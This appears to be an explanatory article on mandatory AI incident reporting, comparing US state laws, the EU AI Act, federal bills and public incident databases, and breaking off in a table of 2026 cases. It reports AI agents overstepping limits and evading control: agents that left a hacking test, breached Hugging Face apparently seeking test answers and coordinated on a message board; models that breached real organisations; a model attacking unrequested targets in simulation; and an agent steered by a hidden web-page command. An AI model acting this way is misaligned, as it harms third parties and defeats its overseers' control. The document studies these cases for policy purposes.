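# Mandatory AI incident reporting and registers of AI development: how to design them and what they can show

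## What incident reports and development registers record

AI incident reporting means sending an account of something that went wrong with an AI system to a body that can act on it or learn from it. Aviation, nuclear power and medicine have had incident reporting systems for decades, and the European Union, China and some US states have passed laws that require AI companies to report certain events. A development register is an authority's list of AI developers, models, training runs or computing clusters, kept whether or not anything has gone wrong.

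Regulators need a register, or something like it, to interpret incident reports. Suppose an authority receives 12 reports of AI agents deleting data in one year and 30 in the next. (An AI agent is a program, built on a language model, that carries out tasks by itself with software tools.) Agents may have become more dangerous, or companies may be running more of them. If agents worked for one million hours in the first year and five million in the second, the rate fell from 12 to 6 reports per million agent-hours, even though the number of reports more than doubled. The denominator of this rate, agent-hours, measures exposure, which is the amount of activity in which incidents could occur. A bare list of models gives only a crude denominator, such as incidents per model or per developer, so a register meant for this purpose must also include some measure of use.

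### From hazard to harm

Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, compare reporting systems in nine safety-critical industries and divide the course of an incident into four stages: hazard, situation, near miss, and harm event. Suppose a company uses an AI agent to clear old files from its servers and forbids it to delete customer records. The agent sometimes mistakes files in use for abandoned ones. This flaw is a hazard, and it does no damage while the agent works on test data. It becomes a situation when the company connects the agent to the server that holds the customer records, because the flaw can now affect the outside world. A near miss occurs when the agent lists those records for deletion and an engineer who happens to be reading the list removes them. If nobody had been reading it, the agent would have deleted the records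 and customers would have lost their orders, which would be a harm event.

Wei and Heim found no consensus definition of "incident" as of July 2025, and they count near misses as incidents. In a narrower sense, an incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm or crossed a limit set for it, and a near miss is an event that could have become an incident but did not. If an agent deletes records its operator told it not to delete, the event is an incident in this narrower sense even if the company restores them from a backup before any customer notices. It may also be a control incident, in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator set.

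Near misses are just as hard to define. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) accepts a near miss only if something outside the system prevented the harm. The case of the engineer who read the list meets that test. If a filter inside the agent had blocked the deletion as designed, the case usually would not qualify, although it would interest a developer who wanted to know how often the filter prevents harm.

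The agent runs on a model that some developer trained. Lawmakers single out frontier models, which are among the most capable general-purpose models, and usually define them by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Training compute works as a legal threshold because a developer can estimate it before training starts, from the size of the model and the amount of data, whereas nobody can test a model's abilities until it exists. A register entry might give the model's name, its developer, its training compute and whether the developer has already put it to internal use, meaning use inside the company, often before or without public release. The developer could file this entry months before the agent first deletes a file. An official who receives the incident report can then look up the model in the register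 and check whether other reports name it.

### The public databases

Three public collections of AI incidents developed without any power to compel reports, and they remain the main open record. Anyone may submit a public source, such as a news article, a court filing or a regulator's notice, to the AI Incident Database. An editor first checks whether the database already holds the event. For new events, Atherton and McGregor prescribe five questions: whether there is a specific event, whether an AI system is identifiable, whether that system helped to cause the event, whether there was harm or credible near harm, and whether the evidence is adequate. To judge causation, the editor asks whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI. A case that passes gets a number, a date, a title and a description of about 500 characters, and later articles about the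 same event are added to the existing entry. The editors record allegations and do not rule on whether they are true. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, counted 148 new entries from May to July 2026, the last numbered 1618. Entry numbers only approximate the total number of entries, since editors sometimes merge duplicates.

AIAAIC (the AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies repository) also takes submissions from anyone and reviews them before publication. For *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025), Agarwal and Nene submitted a test case to both AIAAIC and the AI Incident Database and compared the two. On 5 May 2024, AIAAIC had 905 entries and the AI Incident Database had 657. AIAAIC also lists controversies, such as a complaint that Adobe trained an image model on competitors' images. Whether that is an incident depends on the definition.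 The databases shared only six data fields, and neither held enough information to judge how severe an event was.

The AI Incidents Monitor, run by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, uses software instead of submissions. The software gathers news articles, groups those about the same event and classifies the result. By mid-September 2026 the monitor listed about 17,048 incidents and hazards, roughly ten times the AI Incident Database's total. Much of that difference must come from method, because the monitor counts hazards and doesn't need an editor to write each entry. A machine-written note explains each label. The software labelled an article about possible espionage and disinformation a hazard because no harm had yet occurred, and it labelled the use of AI to write malicious code against industrial control systems an incident under the OECD's definition.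 The monitor also lists an experiment by the startup Emergence in which agents in simulated environments developed their own shorthand. Under the AI Incident Database's rules, that would probably be an "issue", meaning a concern without a qualifying event.

The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* presents a fourth source, a tracker that uses a language model to sort the AI Incident Database's reports by type and severity. The tracker adds no new events, so its agreement with the database is not independent confirmation.

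All of these collections depend on what becomes public, and the two that take submissions depend on very few people. In Agarwal and Nene's data, four named individuals had submitted about half of the AI Incident Database's cases, and the most frequent sources were American and British outlets. This dependence has since grown. In July 2026 the AI Incident Database credited its lead editor with 902 new incidents, more than half of the collection, and named two incident editors in all. Atherton and McGregor themselves warn that prominent companies, spectacular events and English-language reporting are probably overrepresented, and that a lack of entries for a country or sector is no evidence that it has no incidents.

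News reports also give little detail about causes. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) examined 962 incidents and 4,743 reports from the database and concluded that it falls short of its original aim of helping developers avoid one another's failures. The editors had tried to fill the gap by inviting companies to respond, but only 5.8% of new incidents since then had a response. Most AI incidents have no published official investigation, but Richards and colleagues point to one exception. After an automated car killed a pedestrian for the first time, transport authorities published their investigations, and the researcher Carl Macrae used these and other reports to identify 24 distinct sources of risk.

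Events inside AI laboratories can go unrecorded in the AI Incident Database for two reasons. If the agent in the example had deleted a developer's own records during internal use, no journalist would have heard of it, and a volunteer would have had no article to submit. Even if an employee had disclosed the incident, it might still not have qualified, because under the database's guide the presumption is that editors leave out failures that stay inside testing and have no consequential use. Yet Wei and Heim stress that incidents from autonomous AI behaviour can happen before release. Only the developer is sure to know about these incidents, and a legal duty to report is meant to make the developer disclose them.

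### Four purposes and their conflicts

People want warning, learning, accountability and statistics from incident records, but a single record rarely provides all four. When the agent deletes the customer records, other companies that run it want to hear the same night so they can switch it off. Engineers want to know why it happened. CSET's *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, from a Georgetown University policy centre, argues that reporting is valuable for finding root causes, uncovering trends and preventing repeats. Customers want somebody held accountable for the loss, while legislators and insurers want to know how common such losses are. Careful companies also have a reason to want those figures. Sean McGregor, who launched the AI Incident Database, argued in Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* that without good government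 statistics, even the most responsible company will take the blame for harm done by the least responsible.

The sharpest conflict is between learning and accountability. A company that explains frankly why its agent deleted the records also gives the customers' lawyers evidence against it. Slides on the website of NIST, the US standards agency, describe collecting such data as politically challenging because safety data and product liability are inseparable. Publication lets customers and journalists press the company for an answer, but it also gives the company more reason to say as little as possible. Wei and Heim note that firms afraid of litigation may even keep fewer internal records, which would leave investigators with less material.

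For this reason systems that pursue both aims are rare, and Wei and Heim suggest that a government may need a separate system for each. US aviation has separate systems. NASA, which does not regulate airlines, collects voluntary, confidential safety reports, and with certain exceptions the aviation regulator cannot use them for enforcement. NASA's system has received over two million reports since 1975. The railways copied the arrangement, also with NASA in charge, but only 23 of some 800 US railroad companies joined, so a neutral recipient is not enough to persuade an industry to take part. A government also has reason to keep accountability, even if it makes companies less candid. Kesari (2023), cited by Wei and Heim, found that consumers' identity-theft complaints fell by an average of 10.1% under laws that make companies report data breaches to a state's attorney general. The duty to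 report may have deterred careless practice.

Warnings also require earlier reports than statistics do. A few hours after the deletion, the company knows that the records are gone but may not know how many, and it may mistakenly blame the agent for what a faulty script did. That first notice is good enough to alert others but too unreliable to include in statistics. Wei and Heim suggest a phased duty for severe incidents, with a short report soon after discovery and amendments as the investigation proceeds. A statistician would then count the amended reports, and would need the authority that receives them to keep the dates of both versions.

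The reports most useful for learning also differ from those most useful for statistics. Engineers learn from odd, minor and half-understood events, which people report more readily as they come to trust the reporting system. A rise in voluntary near-miss reports may therefore reflect more danger or only more trust, and the count alone cannot show which.

### Seven decisions for a designer

In a 2026 paper in the proceedings of the AAAI conference on artificial intelligence, Wei and Heim identified seven dimensions along which existing incident reporting systems differ. They drew on nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. The paper works well as a checklist but not as a set of instructions, because its cases are centred on the United States and it does not weigh the full costs and benefits of reporting.

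| Decision | Main options | What it settles in the case of the deleted records |
|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Safety learning; accountability for harm | Whether the recipient studies the failure or can penalise the company |
| Who reports, and to whom | Users, victims, third parties, companies, employees, governments | Whether the authority hears from the company alone, or also from its engineer and its customers |
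| Type of incident | Safety; security; rights | Whether it matters that the agent acted alone or that an intruder steered it |
| Level of risk materialisation | Hazards; situations; near misses; harm events | Whether the engineer who caught the deletion in time has anything to report |
| Enforcement | Voluntary; mandatory | Whether the company may keep quiet |
| Anonymity | Open; confidential; anonymous | Who learns the engineer's name |
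| Action after the report | Information sharing; disclosure; audit; regulatory action | Whether other users of the agent hear of it, and whether an inspector calls |

How much an authority learns depends on who reports to it. In a European Commission poll that Wei and Heim cite, consumers with a product problem told the retailer or service provider 81% of the time, the manufacturer 26% and a government agency 10%. A government that relies on the public to report problems will therefore miss most of what users know, unless companies pass on the complaints they receive. Extra channels help even when one already works well. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of the US aviation regulator's records of aircraft collisions with wildlife, and added detail to another 7% that others had already reported.

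*AI Incident Management*, a set of slides by Raunak and Cihon (2026) for a US government workshop, proposed two categories of incident: attacks on an AI system, and harm from its misuse or malfunction. These overlap when, for example, an intruder steers an AI agent into deleting records, and the designer of a reporting system has to decide whether one report is enough. The distinction also affects what to publish, because details of a security weakness can help the next attacker, while engineers elsewhere need details of a safety hazard to learn from it.

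The level of harm that triggers a report largely determines how many reports are filed. One hospital study found that under 1% of reported safety incidents caused major harm, 18% caused minor or temporary harm and 82% caused none. By another estimate, there are up to 300 times as many near misses as harm events. Nobody has established such a ratio for AI. If it is anywhere near as high, requiring reports only of harm events would miss most of the chances to learn, while requiring a report of every near miss could overwhelm the recipient.

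In the nine industries, compulsory reporting generally covers severe harm, while near-miss systems tend to be voluntary. Companies that are legally required to report usually do so openly or in confidence, whereas an individual employee may be willing to report only anonymously, which makes it hard for an investigator to ask follow-up questions. Proposals for AI incident reporting have often omitted these points. Wei and Heim coded 30 articles from a literature review they carried out in 2023 and 2024. Of these, 21 did not discuss anonymity, 18 did not discuss whether reporting would be compulsory, and 14 did not discuss what the recipient would do with a report. Only three covered all seven decisions.

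## Who must report AI incidents now, to whom and how fast

Legislators have begun to make these seven decisions for AI companies, and their choices differ by jurisdiction. From 1 January 2027, if a developer loses control of a model and the model then injures someone, the developer will have 72 hours to tell New York and 15 days to tell California, but no general duty to tell the US federal government. Merken and Scarcella (2026), in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, found that no federal law broadly requires developers to disclose a model's dangerous behaviour before it causes concrete harm.

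California acted first, with the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026. New York followed with the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, and the reporting duty in its *§ 1422. Reporting* (2026) starts a year after California's. Illinois has a closely related statute, SB 315. The EU AI Act has two reporting duties, one for the most capable general-purpose models (Article 55) and one for high-risk systems (Article 73), such as software that ranks job applicants.

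Two bills in the US House of Representatives, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) and the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), would add a federal duty to report AI incidents. Three federal agencies have published voluntary practices, which a law-firm article in the National Law Review summarises.

| Text | Who reports | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Maximum penalty | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
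| California SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations | Tampering with or theft of model weights that causes death or injury; harm from a catastrophic risk; loss of control that causes death or injury; a model deceiving its developer to subvert controls, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour notice, a suitable authority such as the police | $1 million per violation, large developers only | In force |
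| New York RAISE Act | As in California, if the model has a link to New York | The same four events | 72 hours from a determination or a reasonable belief; 24 hours as in California | An office in the Department of Financial Services; for the 24-hour notice, as in California | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation, large developers only | Starts 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Serious incident: death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental-rights law; serious harm to property or the environment | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the voluntary Code of Practice | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | In force; fines possible since August 2026 |
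| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | Serious incident, as above | 15 days from awareness; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure | Market surveillance authority where the incident occurred | Set by member states | Postponed in practice to December 2027 or August 2028 |
| FRONTIER Act | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations | As in California, but with no injury needed for theft of weights or loss of control | 72 hours from a reasonable belief; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | A new Under Secretary of Commerce; for the 24-hour notice, the police | $1 million per violation per day | Bill |
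| AI Incident Reporting Act | Developers that the Commerce Department designates | Evasion of oversight; theft of weights; certain dangerous capabilities; some near misses | 7 days from knowledge or reasonable belief | Secretary of Commerce | $2 million per day | Bill |
| NIST, NSA and CISA practices | Organisations that train or evaluate AI agents | Control incidents and near misses | After any report the law requires | Centres at NIST and NSA | None | Voluntary |

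### California and New York

The two states define a critical safety incident in almost identical words. Much of the definition depends on the term "catastrophic risk", which means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have given expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committed a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded the control of its developer or user. An agent that deleted a company's customer records, as in the earlier example, would therefore trigger neither law unless someone was hurt or the loss was enormous.

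In both states, anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations must report critical safety incidents, whatever their revenue. Only "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million including affiliates, can be fined for failing to report, so the attorney general can't fine a start-up with a frontier model and little revenue. California's maximum fine of $1 million is small even for a large developer, at less than 0.2% of its annual revenue.

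New York's law applies only to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state, and it exempts academic research at accredited universities there. A frontier model on general sale will usually operate in New York, so the territorial limit is likely to matter most for models that a company keeps for internal use elsewhere.

The initial report is short in both states. The form must have fields for the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a plain description, and whether it involved internal use of the model. Members of the public may also file reports, in California through Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. Officials must review every report from a developer, but reviewing reports from the public is optional. Developers may amend a report when they learn more, but neither state requires them to, which is weaker than the phased duty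 Wei and Heim suggested.

The 24-hour rule requires a developer that discovers an incident posing an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury to tell an appropriate authority, which may be the police or a public safety agency. The office that collects AI incident reports could learn of the incident two days later in New York and two weeks later in California. Officials in either state may pass reports on. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that New York's financial regulator may send them to the attorney general, who can also sue for penalties.

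Ahead of New York's start date, the state's financial regulator has opened its portal for filings and its attorney general announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on 17 November 2026, according to a guide in the National Law Review. The reports will go to an office called DIGIT (Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust). Neither New York nor California has published figures yet. California must produce annual summaries of incidents from 2027 and New York from 2028. As Johnson (2025) pointed out, California's summary will be anonymised, so the public won't learn which models were involved.

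### The EU, the UK and China

The EU's duty for general-purpose models covers more companies than the American state laws do. The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10^25 operations to train it, a tenth of the threshold in California and New York. The Act also counts incidents much smaller than a catastrophe as serious, including a single death or serious harm to property that the model led to directly or indirectly.

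Article 55 requires providers to track, document and report serious incidents, along with possible corrective measures, without undue delay, but it doesn't specify a number of days. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), which companies may sign to help show that they comply with the Act, sets deadlines. A signatory has two days to send a first report if its model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach such as the theft of model weights, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. It must then update the AI Office at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and send a final report within 60 days after that. The American state laws leave this full sequence of first report, updates and final report optional.

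A company that doesn't sign the code of practice must still report incidents under Article 55 of the EU AI Act. It has to persuade the AI Office that it reported promptly enough, and the Commission can fine it if it fails to do so. For a company with worldwide turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine, 3% of turnover, is €600 million.

Article 73 requires the provider of a high-risk system to report a serious incident as soon as it has established a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after becoming aware of the incident. As of December 2026, the main high-risk requirements do not yet apply. The EU's Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems such as recruitment software and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.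 Article 73 is in a different chapter, but it binds only providers of high-risk systems, so on the natural reading it has little to apply to until those dates.

The UK has no comparable law for AI developers. In *AI incident reporting*, a paper for the British think tank the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, Shaffer Shane called this a gap in the country's plans. He expected existing regulators to collect some reports but miss new kinds of harm from frontier models, and proposed that the government start with incidents in its own public services. General reporting duties still apply. For example, a company must normally tell the data protection regulator about a breach of personal data within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, whether or not AI caused the breach.

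China's deadlines are shorter but are part of its cybersecurity rules. Since 1 November 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China has required network operators to report the more serious cybersecurity incidents within four hours, and operators of critical information infrastructure to report them within one hour. These rules could apply if an AI agent damaged a network or its data. They probably would not apply if a model deceived its developer during internal use without harming a network or data, although California might require a report.

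### Bills and voluntary practices in Washington

Under California's SB 53, developers must report stolen model weights or loss of control only if the incident leads to death or bodily injury. The FRONTIER Act's main change to this definition is to remove that condition, so the theft or loss of control would be reportable by itself. The bill's penalties would also apply to developers of any size and accumulate daily. A developer that filed 30 days late could face a penalty of up to $30 million, compared with a maximum of $1 million for a single violation in California.

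Reports under the bill would go to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, and any state attorney general could opt in to receive copies. Those who opted in could also sue to enforce the duty, but a federal suit over the same violation would take precedence. A September 2026 copy of LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* page listed the bill as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

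Representative Nathaniel Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act would do less in other respects but require more kinds of report. Besides attempts to evade oversight, it would cover capabilities, such as a model's ability to help people build biological weapons or speed up AI research in ways that threaten national security. It would also cover near misses, where a serious incident was reasonably likely and only luck or an outsider, not the developer's own safeguards, prevented it. The Commerce Department would decide who has to report, with 180 days after enactment to set thresholds and designate the models and developers.

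The bill would also require Commerce to inform congressional leaders and committee chairs within 48 hours of any report that described an imminent or continuing risk of serious harm. Moran hoped that a bill limited to reporting would attract support from both parties and move faster than a broad one, according to PYMNTS's *House Republican Introduces Bill Requiring AI Firms to Report Serious Safety Incidents* (2026). He introduced it on 25 June 2026, and LegiScan's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) page listed it as in committee, with no amendments, the following month.

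Other proposals for gathering information are less strict. The House Science Committee's *H.R. 9333, AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* would have NIST run a voluntary programme for reporting AI flaws, with common definitions and a national database. In the Senate, Mark Warner's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* aims to improve how the government tracks AI security and safety incidents.

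On 16 October 2026, with these bills still before Congress, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published ten recommended practices for handling incidents during the training and evaluation of "super intelligence", the administration's word for AI. The last three deal with reporting. According to the National Law Review's summary, an organisation should first notify everyone whose systems the agent compromised, including those it used only to reach another target, and share timelines and transcripts with their incident responders. It should then meet its legal reporting duties. Next, it should voluntarily send information about control incidents and near misses to specialist centres at NIST and the NSA, focusing on what the agent did without permission and why. Finally, it should tell the public when and where required.

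None of this creates a duty, and the document is expressly not legal guidance. It may still affect companies that ignore it. The National Law Review article predicts that the practices will become a benchmark for judging whether a developer acted reasonably, and that the new definitions will appear in contracts and insurance questionnaires. Lawyers who advise such companies made this prediction, and no court has tested it yet. NIST plans more guidance, including an update to its main manual on incident response, but its road map sets no deadlines, according to MeriTalk.

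### When the clock starts

The event that starts a deadline matters as much as the deadline's length, because a 72-hour deadline can expire after a 15-day one if it starts late enough. All the American and European rules above start the clock when the company learns or decides something, not when the incident happens.

California's reporting deadline runs from the day the developer discovers the critical safety incident. That could mean when an engineer sees that an agent has escaped control and hurt someone, or only when the company's lawyers conclude that those facts meet the legal definition. The second reading would reward a slow legal review.

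New York's wording deals with this problem. Its 72 hours run from when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, or from when it learns facts sufficient for a reasonable belief that one has. Under the second test, a company cannot delay the deadline by postponing its determination once its engineers know such facts. But because the two starting points are joined by "or", a company might argue for the later one. The guide in the National Law Review warns developers not to assume that they can wait for final confirmation, and advises them to record when they learned each fact. The FRONTIER Act would remove the ambiguity by keeping only the reasonable-belief test.

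A rule from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial markets regulator, depends more on the company's own judgement. Merken and Scarcella explain that a public company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of determining that the incident is material, meaning important to investors. The company may not unreasonably delay that determination.

Suppose a developer listed on a US stock exchange hosts patient records for a clinic. On Monday 4 January 2027, one of its agents, running on a frontier model, escapes the developer's control and changes the records without permission, and a wrong dose injures a patient. At 9 a.m. on Thursday 7 January, the clinic reports the injury, and engineers confirm from their logs that the agent made the change. On Monday 11 January, the company's executives determine that the incident is material to investors.

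| Rule | What starts the clock | Start | Due |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York RAISE Act | Facts sufficient for a reasonable belief | Thursday 7 January, 9 a.m. | Sunday 10 January, 9 a.m. |
| SEC disclosure rule | Determination that the incident is material | Monday 11 January | Friday 15 January |
| California SB 53 | Discovery of the incident | Thursday 7 January | Friday 22 January |

Investors would learn of the incident a week before the deadline for telling California's emergency office. If the lawyers did not classify the event as a critical safety incident until 12 January, and California accepted that as the date of discovery, the California deadline would move to 27 January, while New York's would stay at 10 January. If the agent had also altered other patients' doses, putting more people in imminent danger, the 24-hour rule would apply in both states and the company would have to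 tell a suitable authority by Friday morning, 8 January.

The bills would also require reports, by 10 January under the FRONTIER Act and by 14 January under the AI Incident Reporting Act. If the clinic were in the EU and the developer had signed the Code of Practice, a first report on serious harm to health would be due by 22 January, or by 17 January if the patient had died.

None of these calculations includes the three days between the agent's action and the clinic's call. This detection lag, the time between an event and its discovery by someone able to report it, could just as easily have been six months. A developer that discovered the January incident in July could file that month and still be on time under every one of these rules. A short deadline speeds up reporting after discovery but doesn't make companies discover incidents sooner.

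The required contents of the reports also make it hard to measure the lag between an incident and its discovery. California, New York and the FRONTIER Act require the date of the incident but not the date of discovery. The AI Incident Reporting Act requires the date of discovery but does not separately list the date of the incident. Officials need both dates to calculate the lag, and the discovery date to check whether a report was on time. The state offices could fix this by adding a question about the discovery date to their forms.

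### One federal rule or several state rules

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. ArcaMax reported that it would have preempted (overridden) state laws on AI development for three years. The House Democratic Commission on AI came out against the draft within hours, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

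The FRONTIER Act, which the same two sponsors introduced in July, would preempt state law on only three subjects: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing, and incident reporting. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, states would keep their generally applicable laws, their rules on how people deploy and use AI, their protections for minors and their own procurement rules. On incident reporting, however, only the federal duty would apply. The summary describes a ban on "new substantive obligations" and lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as examples of the statutes it targets. All three already exist, so whether the ban would cover them depends largely on how a court would interpret "new". The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that favours the bill, also describes it as taking precedence over new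 state laws.

Supporters of a single rule want to spare developers different requirements in every state. In a statement from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, Representative Scott Peters, a co-sponsor, praised the bill for setting uniform standards instead of a fifty-state patchwork. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, likewise describes New York's 72-hour deadline as another state standard, in tension with the Trump administration's push for a single federal law. A single recipient would also receive every report. If one state receives reports of incidents that another does not, nobody can add their totals without first checking which incidents appear in both.

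According to PYMNTS, opponents argue that Congress should not limit the states before it has comprehensive safeguards in place, since the states have moved faster than Washington in some areas. The bill could leave a gap in reporting, because developers would have to report through a federal system that the Under Secretary would have 180 days to set up. If preemption began on the day the bill became law, developers could go up to six months without having to report to the states or being able to report to the federal government. The sponsors could prevent this by delaying preemption until the system opened.

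Another objection is that a single federal rule would be harder to extend. The Under Secretary could raise the computing threshold by regulation but could not lower it, even if developers learned to build dangerous models with less computation. The California Legislature instead asked the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the definitions every year. If the federal rule preempted state law, a state that wanted reports on smaller models, or on near misses, would have to persuade Congress.

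As written, the FRONTIER Act's reporting duty is no weaker than the state duties it would replace. It matches New York's deadline, covers more events than either New York's or California's law and carries larger penalties, and the attorneys general who opted in could enforce it. The case against preemption depends more on whether Commerce would run the system well and whether Congress would update it. California and New York share a definition and use nearly identical forms, and a developer that meets New York's deadline will usually meet California's too, so the case for preemption is also weaker so far than talk of fifty state rulebooks suggests. The burden on developers would grow if more states passed laws with their own reporting triggers.

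Both states also provide a way to align with a federal standard without preemption. Their offices may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident reporting requirements are substantially equivalent to the state's or stricter. A developer that declares it will follow the designated standard satisfies the state duty by doing so, and violates state law if it fails to meet that standard. New York also requires developers to send the state copies of their federal reports when they file them, which California does not require.

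The AI Incident Reporting Act shows how this might work, since it contains no clause displacing state reporting duties. California could plausibly designate it, because its seven-day deadline is shorter than California's 15 days and the Act's triggers are broader in most respects. New York would find that harder to justify, because seven days is more than twice its own limit. Both states allow guidance to qualify, but the October practices would be a poor fit in either, because sharing information under them is voluntary.

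## Choosing which events must be reported

A trigger is the condition that makes an event reportable. AI laws and bills use three main kinds: a model has harmed someone, a developer has lost control of a model but no harm has occurred, or a test has shown that a model can do something dangerous.

### Harm, loss of control and dangerous capability

Harm is the easiest trigger to apply. A death or a wrecked power station leaves evidence outside the company, so an official can check whether the developer should have reported it. But that evidence also makes the report less informative. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, argue that if developers report only deaths and massive damage, a government learns hardly anything that it and the public wouldn't know anyway. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, describe California's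 SB 53 as a way to generate evidence about AI risks before policymakers commit to stricter rules. Requiring an injury before a report is due would delay that evidence.

If loss of control triggers the duty to report, an incident can be reported before it causes harm. NIST's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) covers control incidents whether or not they harm anyone. Its examples from outside cybersecurity, as listed in the National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, include moving machinery without permission, contacting outsiders and making unauthorised payments. But the definition excludes actions the agent was instructed to take, even if the instructions came from an attacker. If an agent deletes a company's customer records because it read a command hidden in a web page, the event is not a control incident, although customers lose the same orders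 as they would if the agent had acted without instructions. The definition also excludes deliberate misuse, such as the large cyberattack that Anthropic reported in November 2025. A state-linked group had divided the work into tasks that looked harmless, and Anthropic's model Claude carried them out as instructed.

A capability trigger can produce a report before anything goes wrong. Fortune (2026) reported that in August 2026 OpenAI announced that its forthcoming model Astra might be able to carry out sophisticated cyberattacks on its own, and paused some internal work on it. Astra had harmed nobody, so only a capability trigger would have made that finding reportable. The US Commerce Department proposed such a rule in 2024, which would have required developers to report the results of tests for dangerous abilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, according to TechTarget's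 *U.S. begins rulemaking for AI developers on riskiest models*. A draft bill from Anthropic would require outside evaluators to report an imminent risk of mass casualties or of more than $1 billion in damage within 72 hours of an assessment, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*.

A developer can avoid this trigger by not looking for risks. Arnold and Llerena warn that if a duty to report arises only from a risk assessment, and no rule sets a minimum standard for the assessment, a company has reason to skip it or do it badly. Regular reports reduce the problem because they don't depend on a finding. According to the Cal OES website, California already requires large developers to send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer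 chooses. But because the requirement covers "any assessment", a developer is still free to assess little.

Ortega (2025), in *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, proposes a single test instead of a list of reportable events. Before releasing a model, the developer writes a structured argument that the model does not threaten national security. The argument consists of specific claims, for example that the model cannot help a technically minded user without security expertise to find and exploit software flaws. Any event that weakens one of these claims is an incident, which the developer must report within 24 hours of discovering it. The test would cover events that legislators did not foresee. But it would also let the developer influence what it must report, since vague claims are hard to weaken, so an authority would have to review the claims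 before relying on them. Ortega designed the scheme for publicly released models, although he notes that developers could also write such arguments for internal use.

### Three cases from 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was running an internal test of how well its models could hack. Agents built on those models left the test environment, broke into Hugging Face, a public platform for AI models and datasets, and reached a production database. They were apparently looking for the answers to the test. Hugging Face detected the intrusion, stopped it without help and announced it on 16 July. According to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, OpenAI connected the attack to its own testing only days after Hugging Face shut it down. OpenAI told the public about the connection on 21 July. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported that about 1,200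 agents had found a shared message board and about 700 of them had joined the attack.

Anthropic made a similar disclosure on 30 July. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reported that three of Anthropic's models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations, and that malicious software from one of the models had run on 15 systems. The evaluations dated back to April, so the public learned of the earliest one at least three months afterwards. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) notes that soon after the Hugging Face breach, developers identified similar incidents that nobody had previously discovered or disclosed.

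The third case did not affect any real organisation. Before Astra's release, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave it tasks in a simulated network with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off. In 29.2% of runs, Astra completed an unrequested attack on simulated targets outside its task, compared with 6.3% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). AISI published the results on 28 September.

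The table applies each text as if it had been in force at the time. Except for California's answer on the Hugging Face breach, the entries are interpretations of the wording that no authority has confirmed.

| Text | OpenAI agents at Hugging Face | Anthropic models at three organisations | Astra in AISI's simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 and New York RAISE Act | No, according to California officials | No, according to Mission Local's account of SB 53 | No |
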